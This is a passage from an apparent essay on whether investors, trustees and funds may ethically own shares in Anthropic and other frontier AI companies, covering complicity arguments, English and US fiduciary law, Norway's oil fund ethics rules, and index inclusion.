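The defence of a careful developer doesn't deny any of this. It has three steps:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not this one does.
2. A careful company at the frontier can study the most advanced models, set standards that rivals copy, and get a hearing from governments.
3. These gains are larger than whatever the company adds to the speed of the race.

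The reaction to Amodei's essay is some evidence for the second step. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down, and they would probably have paid less attention to a critic with no models of his own. The third step is more doubtful. Randall reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, and that it made $517 billion of commitments for computing power in the eleven months to August. Growth that fast puts pressure on rivals to keep up. Gil Luria, an analyst, thought investors had little reason to worry about the talk of slowing down, since neither company was offering to give up its listing, its computing power or its next models. According to City AM, Samuel Marks, who works on AI oversight at Anthropic, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going.

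Specialists disagree about whether Anthropic makes catastrophe more or less likely. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a mixed verdict, arguing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the problem demands. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with Anthropic in the race. Its defenders think the chance would be perhaps 11% without it, its critics think perhaps 9%, and no experiment can show which estimate is right.

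Someone who refuses the shares on grounds of duty has already decided that "somebody else would own them anyway" is no excuse for her, so she can't easily accept the company's defence that "somebody else would build it anyway". Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company makes things better than they would otherwise be, as Jim would have by shooting one villager to save nineteen. But the villagers were begging Jim to do it. Nobody has shown that the people at risk from AI want Anthropic to take the risk on their behalf, and they surely disagree among themselves.

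On balance, the argument from consent is strong enough to put the burden of proof on the developers. The careful-developer defence is a serious attempt to meet that burden, but nobody can yet verify it. An investor who has weighed both and sides with the company isn't callous, since she believes it is doing no wrong in which she could share. An undecided investor can treat possible complicity as a reason not to invest, and she gives up little by staying out, because Anthropic is one of thousands of companies whose shares she could buy.

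She should also be wary of how convenient the defence is. "Ours is the safest of the rivals" is the kind of excuse that, on Cannon's account, owners absorb, because it flatters them and evidence is unlikely to refute it soon. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, and anyone holding that gain has a motive to find the argument convincing.

If the complaint about safety branding is right and Anthropic misled people about how careful it is, those who bought shares because they trusted its safety claims are partly its victims. They would have a good excuse for buying the shares, but not for ignoring the evidence once they had seen it.

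### Investors who exist to make AI safer

The argument from integrity applies mainly to organisations and donors whose purpose is to prevent AI disasters. Only some of them are comparable to a cancer charity investing in tobacco. Many people who work on AI safety think that someone careful has to be at the frontier, whereas no cancer charity thinks that backing a more careful cigarette company is the way to end lung cancer. A safety charity that wants frontier development to stop would betray its purpose by owning shares in Anthropic, but one that wants to improve the companies from within might not.

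Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a choice much like George's. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, studying among other things how AI might go badly, before he took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. Unlike George, he can say that his own work affects how the system behaves, and therefore the risks he was worried about. A shareholder can't say this, because her money goes to the whole company and she can't direct it to the safety team.

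Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the most instructive case. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, reproduces part of a New York Times report about them. They were among Anthropic's earliest investors, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 they transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The stake was worth billions of dollars by the day Anthropic went public. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down.

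The transfer answers the objection to profiting from a danger to other people, but it can't answer the objection to enabling that danger, because their money helped start the company when it had few other backers. If Anthropic turns out to have made the world more dangerous, they contributed to that in a way no buyer on the exchange could have, though with a good motive and without knowing what the company would become. Whether they are still connected to the company through ownership depends on how much say they have over the nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name.

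Moskovitz isn't being hypocritical when he demands a slowdown while a nonprofit he chose holds billions in Anthropic, because he hasn't said that owning Anthropic is wrong. A slowdown would also probably reduce the value of the stake, so he is like the shareholder who asks the explosives company to move its depot at its own expense. His present criticism doesn't show that the original investment lacked integrity either, since the same commitment to safety could be a reason both to back a careful new company in 2021 and to oppose its pace in 2026.

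The secrecy is harder to defend. Moskovitz is the largest funder of nonprofits working on AI safety. If the unnamed nonprofit makes grants in the same field, people whose job is to judge Anthropic may depend on its share price for funding. Holding the shares could make financial sense as a form of Roth Tran's mission hedging, since they should do well when AI advances quickly and safety work needs more money. But outsiders can't judge the hedge or the conflict of interest without knowing who holds the shares and what the money is for. Naming the nonprofit would put very little burden on the couple.

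Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI risk research, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He has said he invests in AI companies to have some say over safety and to displace investors who are less concerned about it. In a 2023 interview with the news site Semafor, he doubted whether this approach had worked.

Tallinn's second reason concerns whose money the company takes, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna spoke only of what they hoped the company would do. Displacing other investors makes most sense if the company would have raised the money anyway, because Tallinn's investment then speeds nothing up and gives him a voice that someone careless would otherwise have had. If other money was scarce, he displaced nobody and helped to create the company, which is justified only if the company is a good thing. Any investors he did displace still had their money, and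 some may have put it into a less careful laboratory.

All three investors gave reasons that depend on results, and none appealed to clean hands. For people like them, integrity mostly means being honest about whether they are getting those results, which is easier if they decide beforehand what would show that the plan had failed. For an early backer of Anthropic, the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause might have been such a sign.

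### What buying or declining would express

Investors bought into Anthropic for different reasons. During the company's May funding round, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital spoke of an "enormous opportunity", according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Nvidia and the other chip companies in the private sale were also backing a large customer for their industry. Other buyers may trust the company, or want the most careful competitor to win. A stranger who knows only that someone owns the shares can't tell why she bought them.

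An investor who wants her investment to express support for the safer rival would have to say so. Even then, she would struggle to satisfy Liberman's rule that there be no other reasonable way to support the good side of a company, because she could fund safety research directly. If she praises Anthropic's caution while profiting from its growth, people may also doubt which of the two she cares about.

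Declining the shares is just as ambiguous. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, opposed the listing because he thought workers and retirees would lose their savings. He pointed to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments and to figures for 2026 that no auditor had formally checked. The people who signed the petition reported in Combs (2026), *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, feared for people's lives. A fund that declined without giving a reason could have agreed with either, or found the shares too expensive at $83.

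Rallies gave burning a draft card its meaning, but the statement and the protest haven't yet made the meaning of refusing to invest clearer. The protesters wanted a law against recursive self-improvement, and the statement doesn't mention owning shares. Some of its signatories, including Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Elon Musk's xAI, founded or work for other AI companies. An investor who avoids Anthropic but keeps her shares in Alphabet and Microsoft may therefore seem to be taking sides between competitors. If she objects to frontier AI itself, she has to treat every frontier company alike or explain why Anthropic is worse.

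This leaves most people with a weak expressive reason not to invest, and those who have already spoken out with a stronger one. Someone who signed the statement and then bought the shares for profit would show that she didn't take its charge of recklessness very seriously. Levine and SOC Investment Group are in a less awkward position because they asked for a delay and for answers. If they buy later, they should explain what changed.

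### When the possible harm is everyone's death

The danger from frontier AI may seem so large that the consequences of investing outweigh every other reason. The fund that put $147 million into Anthropic supplied about 0.16% of the company's proceeds from the public offering. Suppose those proceeds raised the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, the fund's proportionate share would be about 1,300 deaths on average. If other buyers would have replaced 99% of its money, refusing to invest would still have prevented about 13 deaths on average.

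For someone confident of those numbers, that is a better reason to refuse than any concern about taint. But if the offering lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, because a careful company gained ground on careless ones, refusing would have meant 13 more deaths. Higher stakes make it more important to know whether the offering raises or lowers the risk, but no easier to find out. For an investor who can't say which is more likely, the two estimates roughly cancel.

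So consequences are the strongest consideration only for people with a firm view of Anthropic's effect on the world, and those people usually have more effective options than refusing shares. A critic who believes that the company endangers everyone should campaign for regulation or fund research, which could matter far more than where she keeps her savings. People who are undecided have to rely on reasons that don't depend on whether the company's effect is good or bad, mainly the argument from consent. They can be quite unsure whether Anthropic raises or lowers the total risk and still think that no private company should take such a gamble with other people's lives.

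The scale of the harm does strengthen that objection, because graver dangers demand more care before buying. But an investor's responsibility doesn't grow in simple proportion to the harm. It would be absurd to tell someone who owns a ten-millionth of the company that she answers for 800 deaths because eight billion people could die. The checking that Daskal asks of shareholders can be light for a furniture company. If a company's prospectus mentions the end of humanity, an investor who picks the shares herself should at least read the warnings and judge whether the company's precautions are adequate.

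Very high stakes can also weaken the duty to avoid involvement, as they did for Jim. An investor who could make a frontier company safer should probably be willing to own part of it. An early backer with a board seat might have been able to do so, but a fund that owns a thousandth of a percent of a company its founders control can hardly claim the same exemption.

Extinction also differs from other disasters because it would leave no survivors to compensate. If the depot exploded, its shareholders could make amends afterwards. An owner who believes that AI might kill everyone can't plan on that, so she has to provide whatever she owes the people she helps to endanger while the company is still making money. The nearest equivalent to paying for the town's fire service would be to spend her gains on research and regulation that make the catastrophe less likely.

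## Whether trustees may refuse on these grounds

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna could give away their stake in Anthropic because it belonged to them. Pension trustees with the same doubts about a company hold its shares on behalf of the fund's members. If the trustees refuse to own the shares in order to keep their own hands clean, the members bear any loss.

That loss is easy to exaggerate. Suppose the pension fund has 500,000 members and sells its $150 million holding in the dangerous company. If those shares then double while the replacements stay flat, the members are worse off by $300 each. If the shares halve, they are better off by $150 each. The refusal is therefore a small bet that may cost nothing on average, but the trustees are making it for reasons unrelated to anyone's pension. Who bears any loss depends on the scheme. An employer that has promised fixed pensions usually has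 to make up a shortfall, whereas members with individual accounts bear it themselves. A charity's losses fall on the people it would have helped.

Fiduciary duty has two main parts, loyalty and prudence. Loyalty requires trustees to act for the beneficiaries, or for a charity's purposes, and not for themselves or anyone else. Prudence requires care, skill and a sensible spread of risk. Leaving out one company among thousands rarely breaches the duty of prudence, so the legal argument is mostly about loyalty.

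### What English judges have allowed

The leading English case, *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), concerned the mineworkers' pension scheme. The National Coal Board and the miners' union each appointed five of the scheme's ten trustees, and the union's five included its president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped adding to its foreign investments, gradually withdrew from those it had, and kept out of industries that competed with coal. Sir Robert Megarry ruled that this breached their duty. Many beneficiaries had left the mines or were miners' widows and children, and they depended much more on the scheme's returns than on the price of coal.

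Megarry held that trustees must pursue the beneficiaries' best interests, which are normally financial, whatever they themselves think of South Africa, tobacco or arms. He added that trustees might even have to act "dishonourably", though not illegally, if the beneficiaries' interests required it. A trustee's own integrity therefore gives her no right to turn down a profitable investment. But Megarry allowed one exception, where all the beneficiaries are adults with strict moral views who might prefer a smaller income to a larger one from "evil and tainted sources". So taint can count in law if it is the beneficiaries who object to it. He expected such cases to be very rare, and the beneficiaries of a large scheme could not be expected to agree unanimously.

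In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed an easier test. Pension trustees may act on a moral concern if they have good reason to think members share it and the decision doesn't risk significant financial harm. A treaty can give them that reason, as the one banning cluster bombs does. When members are plainly divided, trustees should stick to financial considerations. Refusing to invest in frontier AI would fail this test in most schemes today, since no treaty bans the technology and members surely disagree about it.

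Charities have more freedom, because a charity exists for a purpose. In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1991), the Bishop of Oxford argued that the body managing the Church of England's investments should give more weight to Christian ethics. It already avoided arms, gambling, alcohol and tobacco, but the bishop's approach would have excluded more than a third of the British stock market by value. Sir Donald Nicholls rejected the claim, but said a charity may refuse investments that conflict with its aims, such as tobacco shares for a cancer charity or arms shares for a Quaker one. It may also refuse an investment that would drive away supporters or make people unwilling to accept its help, after weighing that damage against the financial loss. Where people merely disagree about the morality of an investment, trustees can accommodate the objectors only if there is no risk of significant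 financial harm. Nicholls said trustees must not use investments to make moral statements at the charity's expense.

*Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022) went further. The trustees of two family charities that worked on environmental protection wanted to exclude investments out of line with the Paris climate agreement, a policy that ruled out more than half of listed companies. Mr Justice Michael Green approved the policy. He held that trustees have discretion to exclude investments that may conflict with the charity's purposes, and should weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the conflict against those of the financial effect. They can also consider the charity's reputation and the risk of losing donors. But they should be careful about making decisions on purely moral grounds, because supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree.

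English charity law thus recognises integrity as a reason to refuse an investment when the integrity is the institution's own. Green's test does not depend on whether selling the shares would cut emissions, so a charity can refuse to invest in a harm it exists to prevent even if refusing does nothing to reduce that harm. The loss of donors is a difference-making reason, since it affects the charity's income. Complicity and taint do not count as separate reasons. The children's charity that inherited explosives shares couldn't justify an expensive sale by saying that its trustees felt tainted, but it could say that an explosion would kill the children it exists to help.

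### Why an American trustee's motives matter

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 governs most private employers' pension plans in the United States. It requires those in charge to act "solely in the interest of" the members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and paying reasonable costs. In 2014 the Supreme Court said that "benefits" here means financial benefits. That seems to rule out Megarry's exception, even for a plan whose members all believe that tobacco money is tainted.

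The Labor Department has long let trustees use other considerations to break a tie between investments, but it keeps changing what counts as a tie. Its 2020 rule allowed moral considerations only when trustees couldn't distinguish two investments on financial grounds. The 2022 rule allowed them when two investments would serve the plan's financial interests equally well, and in 2025 the department told a federal appeals court that it would replace that rule too. Neither rule let trustees give up returns or take extra risk for a moral purpose, and no regulation can override the Act. Trustees might still be allowed to swap one company for another with the same prospects, which would cost the plan nothing on average.

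Even then the trustees' motives matter. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees' retirement plan by letting its own corporate interests, and the environmental and social aims of the fund manager BlackRock, influence how the plan was run. In September he awarded no damages because the employees hadn't proved any loss. The law gives no weight to a trustee's wish to keep her hands clean, but she can refuse shares in a frontier AI company if she honestly thinks the price is too high given the risk of lawsuits, new regulation or a disaster. If she thinks the shares are a good investment and invents a financial objection, she is being dishonest as well as disloyal.

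### How Norway put complicity into its rules

A state can decide what its own fund is for. The Norwegian oil fund, now worth about $2.1 trillion, has had ethical guidelines since 1 December 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Graver Committee and Ethical Guidelines* (2007). The guidelines followed the Graver Committee's reasoning. Under the text in La'o Hamutuk's *Ethical Guidelines for the Norwegian Government Petroleum Fund*, the fund was to avoid any investment with "an unacceptable risk" that the fund itself was contributing to unethical acts, such as gross violations of human rights. To avoid this complicity, it was to screen out makers of certain weapons and exclude other companies when the risk of contributing was too high. Its engagement with companies, through voting, was meant to promote long-term returns.

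The rules later developed into two sets of criteria. Product criteria cover what a company makes, and exclusion is mandatory for companies that make products such as tobacco, recreational cannabis or nuclear weapons. Conduct criteria cover how a company behaves, for instance whether it is responsible for severe environmental damage or contributes to a state's violations of international law, and exclusion on these grounds is optional. The division resembles Budolfson's test of whether a harm is essential to a business.

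Under these rules, the independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended excluding them or putting them under public observation. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, made the decision and could choose engagement instead. The council's report, *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, says that the council assessed more than 1,000 cases in that period. On its advice, the bank excluded 88 companies, put 23 under observation and chose engagement for ten. By the end of 2025 the bank had also excluded 65 companies over coal, without the council's involvement. The council made its assessments independently of financial and political considerations, so it did not consider the cost of selling the shares when judging whether a company's conduct was unacceptable.

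In the hardest cases, the fund owned a company that supplied a state, and the state committed the wrong. According to the Council on Ethics, a company can "contribute" under the rules without being legally complicit. A government committee led by Ola Mestad advised in 2020 that the company's involvement should normally be close, but that a looser connection could be enough if the abuses were especially serious and foreseeable. The council also asked whether the company's products were specially adapted for the conflict. These tests all concern the link between company and state. The rules presuppose the link between fund and company, although philosophers find that link harder to explain.

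### Why parliament suspended the rules

In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel was using in the Palestinian territories. The US State Department objected. On 23 October the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told the Norwegian parliament that the council might go on to investigate much larger companies. He named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which a United Nations rapporteur had linked to Israel's occupation and its war in Gaza (Stortinget, 2025). He added that the council was already assessing several technology companies. He said that a fund that couldn't own the world's largest companies could hardly remain a global index fund.

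Fear of having to sell shares in large technology companies was therefore an openly stated reason for the suspension. Stoltenberg repeated it in The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025), although he spoke of "a possibility", not a recommendation the council had made. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) valued the holdings at risk at up to $230 billion. The immediate issue was the companies' work for Israel, including cloud and AI services, rather than the danger that frontier AI might pose to everyone.

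Stoltenberg had other reasons too. Civilian and military technology had become harder to separate, and wars could develop faster than the council's slow procedures could respond. Norway was also buying warships and fighter aircraft from companies that the fund had excluded for helping to make nuclear weapons. He found it strange that Norway considered it ethical to pay these companies large sums but unethical to receive much smaller sums from them as an investor.

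Parliament voted 85 to 17 for the change on 4 November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The governing Labour Party won with the votes of its main opponents on the right and against its usual allies on the left. Three days later the ministry issued interim rules and appointed a committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, to review the whole framework. The council can no longer recommend exclusion and instead sends the bank confidential assessments. The bank can then talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them within its financial mandate. ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by anti-nuclear campaigners, objects that parliament suspended the council's work without the usual committee stage.

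Seven companies made up 16% of the fund's shares by value, and Stoltenberg said that without them the fund would have been 1,140 billion kroner smaller after five years. That explains his worry, but it doesn't measure what exclusion would cost, because nobody knew in 2020 that those seven would do so well. A fund can predict, however, that leaving them out would make its returns less certain. If the seven beat its other shares by ten percentage points in a year, a fund without them would earn 1.6 points less on its shares. The fund has about 70% of its 20,000 billion kroner in shares, so it would earn some 220 billion kroner less. If the seven lagged by ten points, it would gain as much. This is a serious risk for a country that pays for more than a quarter of its budget out of the fund. Academics quoted by the pensions magazine IPE praised Stoltenberg for protecting a successful approach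 from large, "arbitrary" exclusions.

The obvious objection is that the biggest companies get special treatment. Arild Hermstad, the leader of the Greens, told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, "If you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing* makes the same complaint, and suggests that the government expected more technology companies to be excluded over ethical problems with social media and AI.

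### What the 2026 review proposed

Gjedrem's committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), from the business school where one of the members teaches, summarises the proposals. The fund would keep two ethical obligations: to contribute to the welfare of present and future generations, and to "seek to avoid" companies that carry an unacceptable risk of contributing to, or being responsible for, serious breaches of ethical standards. When the council finds such a risk, the bank should generally try to influence the company first, and exclude it if that fails. The council would stay independent, but the bank would choose the response without its advice. The public would still learn which companies the bank had excluded and why.

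Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that the committee would let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The committee thinks extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and weaken its long-term returns. It would leave the rules on coal and greenhouse gas emissions as they are, but the Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance told Tveitdal that giving financial considerations more weight would weaken those rules in practice.

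Nuclear weapons caused the loudest argument. The fund would continue to exclude their makers, except for companies from the United States, Britain and France, the allied countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Gjedrem said that it was "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the treaty, according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026) reported that the Norwegian Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal. Fawzi Warsame, the leader of Labour's youth wing, said that Norway couldn't rely on "earning money at the risk of wiping out humanity", according to Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026). The Liberals also objected, the Conservatives were noncommittal, and the Progress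 Party welcomed the change.

The government has not announced a decision. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said on the day of the report that it would go to public consultation before his government formed a view. The Norwegian government's *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations* describes the next step as a white paper to parliament. Stoltenberg has told LO (2026), the trade union confederation, that the updated framework will apply from 2027 and rest on UN and OECD standards for business. The interim rules stay in force until then.

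### Whether the duty survives the exceptions

A duty can be outweighed and still be a duty. If you miss lunch with a friend to take an injured stranger to hospital, you are right to break your promise, but you still owe your friend an explanation. A fund that keeps shares in a company involved in grave abuses, because selling them would damage pensions, should likewise say what it is keeping and why, press the company to change, and set a date for reconsidering. Under the interim rules the council's assessments are secret, so an outsider can't tell whether the bank decided that the duty was outweighed or simply forgot it. Publishing the reasons for exclusions doesn't solve this, because the fund most needs to give reasons for the companies it keeps.

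Putting engagement first is compatible with a duty to avoid complicity if it meets Langtry's condition for reformers, which is that they have a real chance of ending the misconduct within a reasonable time. Norway's fund has better prospects than most investors because it owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But a few meetings are unlikely to persuade a company to give up the conduct it makes its money from. Without a deadline, the bank could remain complicit for years.

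Financial returns are harder to accommodate. The larger a company is, the more it costs to exclude, but the fund also has more invested in it and collects more of its profits. If cost alone decided, the fund would be released from the duty to exclude where it was most involved. There is some reason to treat very large companies differently, because doubling the size of an excluded holding roughly quadruples the extra variance in the fund's returns (compared with the index) but only doubles its stake in the misconduct. That could justify requiring stronger evidence, or a longer attempt at engagement, before the fund sells a very large company, but it couldn't justify keeping the company regardless of what it did.

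If Gjedrem is right that making these weapons is ethical, the nuclear exception doesn't trade the duty away, because there is no wrong to be complicit in. But then the exception draws the line in the wrong place. China is also a recognised nuclear power under the treaty, yet the fund still couldn't invest in its weapons makers because China isn't Norway's ally. The older rule covered weapons whose normal use violates basic humanitarian principles, and an allied warhead would kill civilians as indiscriminately as any other. The committee's real ground must be that allied weapons protect Norway. That is a respectable reason for wanting allies to have them, but a much less obvious reason for a pension fund to own their makers, since by the ordinary no-difference argument NATO's deterrent will be just as strong without Norway's shareholding.

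Stoltenberg compared buying from these companies with investing in them. On the enabling account, buying frigates involves Norway more seriously than holding shares does, because Norway pays the companies for the frigates. The best reply is that Norway needs frigates and few companies can build them, whereas it can choose from thousands of other shares. It would still look self-indulgent to rely on a weapon for protection while refusing a small part of its makers' profits as tainted. Someone who thinks the weapons are wrong should want Norway to stop relying on them, as many of the critics do. For everyone else, the exclusion is hard to defend on clean-hands grounds.

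The exception also creates an expressive problem. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that others may see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy. A rule that admits an ally's weapons makers and rejects everyone else's would encourage that view.

### Whose integrity counts

The trustees' own consciences are the weakest ground for refusing, because trustees chose the job and can resign. The beneficiaries' moral views are a better ground, but most beneficiaries of Norway's fund have no say. The Norwegian government's Graver Committee pointed out that the fund belongs partly to future generations, who can't choose its manager and whose ethical views nobody knows. It therefore looked for principles that people with different moral outlooks already shared and that had been stable in Norwegian policy.

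The nuclear rule shows how difficult that is. In 2021 a unanimous parliament extended it to submarines and other delivery systems, and five years later a government committee proposed to reopen the fund to many of the same companies. Either the consensus was shallower than it looked or the war in Ukraine changed people's minds. In *Fra ekspertetikk til folkemoral*, Tjøtta (2026), an economist at the University of Bergen, objects to leaving such questions to experts who compare each new case with the man holding the door for a bank robber. He wants a framework built on ordinary people's morality instead.

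Ordinary people may be willing to accept lower returns. The aid organisation Norsk Folkehjelp cites a poll in which 73% of Norwegians would rather the fund earned a little less if that helped to avoid human rights abuses. But the question mentions only a small loss and suggests that accepting it would prevent abuses. Someone could say yes and still see no point in a sale that prevents nothing. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, asks whether a welfare state that depends so heavily on the fund can still afford its principles. A better poll would state a realistic cost, explain that somebody else would buy the shares, and ask whether Norway should own them.

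Parliament is still the right body to decide for Norway. It can commit the country to a position, as a board can commit a charity, and voters who dislike the result can change it. Experts are better placed to find out what a company has done than to say how much the country should pay to avoid investing in it, so the council's independence is most valuable when it is establishing the facts. A private pension scheme has no parliament, and its members mostly joined because of where they work. Where they have individual accounts, the trustees can offer a fund that leaves out the disputed company, and members who object to the company can choose that fund at their own expense. Where everyone shares one pool, the trustees can only ask the members what they think, and a narrow majority shouldn't be enough to justify using the minority's pension money to satisfy the majority's conscience.

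## What institutional investors can do about their AI holdings

Trustees who are free to refuse AI shares must first find out which ones they own, and many own more than they chose to. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) calculated that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, in October 2026. That list is broad, with eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment alongside 29 companies that work on AI directly. But the index is concentrated however AI companies are defined. Its ten largest companies reached a record 43% of it in July, according to *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026). Global indexes are less concentrated. At the end of October, Nvidia, which designs AI chips, made up 5.25% of MSCI's index of companies in developed countries, Microsoft 4.11% and Alphabet 3.28%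 (MSCI, 2026).

### How institutions come to own AI companies

When a pension fund invests through an index fund, it owns whatever the index provider adds, so nobody at the pension fund decides that a particular AI company is worth owning. Institutions also pick shares themselves or hire managers to do it. Either way, their exposure can rise without any purchase because companies they already own invest more in AI, as Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’* points out.

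Institutions usually invest in private companies through venture capital funds. The institution commits money for about ten years, and the fund manager chooses the start-ups. Public pension plans can profit from private companies. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest American plans stood to gain from Anthropic.

Bonds are the least visible way to invest in AI. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* describes data-centre deals with triple-A ratings, including one backed by a single redeveloped site in Illinois, so a cautious bond fund may be financing AI without its clients noticing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, borrowed $20 billion from bond investors soon after listing in June. Radiocor's *Anthropic*, an Italian wire story citing the Financial Times, reports a $63 billion financing for Anthropic's chips and names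 the investment firm Blackstone among the company's main funders.

A lender's moral position is almost the reverse of a shareholder's. The directors don't run the company for its bondholders, who have no votes and no share of the growth. But the buyer of a new bond gives the company money, unlike the buyer of an existing share. Trustees who object to enabling frontier AI should therefore worry more about a new bond that pays for Anthropic's chips than about Anthropic shares bought on the exchange. Their objection is much weaker for a bond on a data centre that also rents space to hospitals and banks.

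### How a newly listed company enters an index

Most big indexes weight a company by its free float, the shares the public can trade. If investors value a company at $1.5 trillion but only 6% of its shares trade freely, these indexes count it as a $90 billion company. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) therefore estimated that Anthropic would start at only 0.10% to 0.15% of Vanguard's world stock fund.

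Index providers differ much more over timing. Several broad indexes can add a very large, newly listed company after five trading days, and MSCI's can after ten. The S&P 500 requires a wait of at least 12 months and a profit both in the latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. The Nasdaq-100, which covers large non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, used to take months. It now takes only 15 trading days because some providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX listed, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026).

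Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. More than 200 products with over $800 billion follow that index, and they may have to buy roughly $6 billion of the shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) reports the bank Berenberg's estimate that index funds of all kinds could buy over $19 billion in the first month. This strengthens the argument that refusing to invest changes nothing, because an investor who declines the shares now leaves them to a market with billions of dollars in funds whose rules require them to buy, whether or not the company is safe.

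Anthropic's weight in the index is also likely to grow. At the closing price on 3 December, the shares sold in the offering were worth about $136 billion, or 0.15% of MSCI's $89.6 trillion index. If every Anthropic share traded freely, the company would make up about 1.7%. Founders and strategic partners will probably keep many of their shares, so the weight may never reach 1.7%, but early investors and employees will sell some of theirs. Trustees who think 0.15% is too small to matter should decide now what weight would make them reconsider.

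### A $1 billion endowment

Suppose a university has a $1 billion endowment and no official position on AI. Its trustees have concluded, tentatively, that frontier AI companies wrong the public by imposing this risk. They own four things that trouble them:

- $5 million of new shares, which they bought in Anthropic's offering;
- $20 million in a venture fund that has a tenth of its money in Anthropic;
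- $500 million in a fund that tracks MSCI's index, which includes $16.4 million of Alphabet;
- $10 million of Nvidia shares, which they hold directly.

The last column of the table shows how much the endowment would miss in a year when the company beat its replacement by 30 percentage points. If the company lagged by 30 points instead, refusing would save the same amount.

| Holding | Stake in the company | Main reason to refuse | Strength | Gain missed in a good year |
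|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Anthropic shares | $5 million | Choosing to own a business built on the danger | Moderate | $1.5 million |
| Venture fund | $2 million | Supplying money when it was scarce | Weak now, stronger for the next fund | $0.6 million |
| Alphabet in the index fund | $16.4 million | Ownership at one remove | Weak | $4.9 million |
| Nvidia shares | $10 million | Owning a key supplier | Weak to moderate | $3 million |

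More of the reasons for refusing to invest apply to the Anthropic shares than to any other holding. The trustees picked the company by name after it had warned them about extinction, and it sells little besides AI. About $4.9 million of their money went to the company, although other buyers would readily have put in the same amount. Anyone who heard about the purchase could also fairly conclude that the danger hadn't deterred the university. The case against the shares is only moderate because the alleged wrong is disputed and because the founders' control means Anthropic is run less for outside shareholders.

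Buying $5 million of these shares would make the endowment less diversified, because the index fund would hold about $760,000 of Anthropic anyway. By refusing them, the trustees would give up the chance of a quick profit. The shares closed below their $83 offer price as recently as 25 November, but by 3 December they were at $121.04, which made the university's $5 million worth $7.3 million.

If the venture fund backed Anthropic in its early years, it did more to enable the company than any other holding here. But the university has a good excuse, because it handed its money over before it knew what the manager would buy. Leaving early is also expensive, because investors have to sell their whole interest in the fund, often at a discount. A 10% discount would cost the university $2 million, as much as its entire stake in Anthropic. The trustees would do better to wait until the fund sells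 its shares or passes them on to investors, as venture funds usually do some time after a listing. Before they commit to the manager's next fund, they can ask for the right to opt out of particular deals. Refusing then would make a difference, because a start-up may have few other backers.

Alphabet is the largest holding in the table and gives the weakest reason to refuse. The university holds it through an index it chose, and frontier AI isn't essential to Alphabet's business. To drop Alphabet, the trustees would have to move the whole $500 million to another fund. Fidelity's sustainability fund charges more than its total market fund, and the same difference in fees would cost the university an extra $475,000 a year, though a large investor could probably negotiate lower fees.

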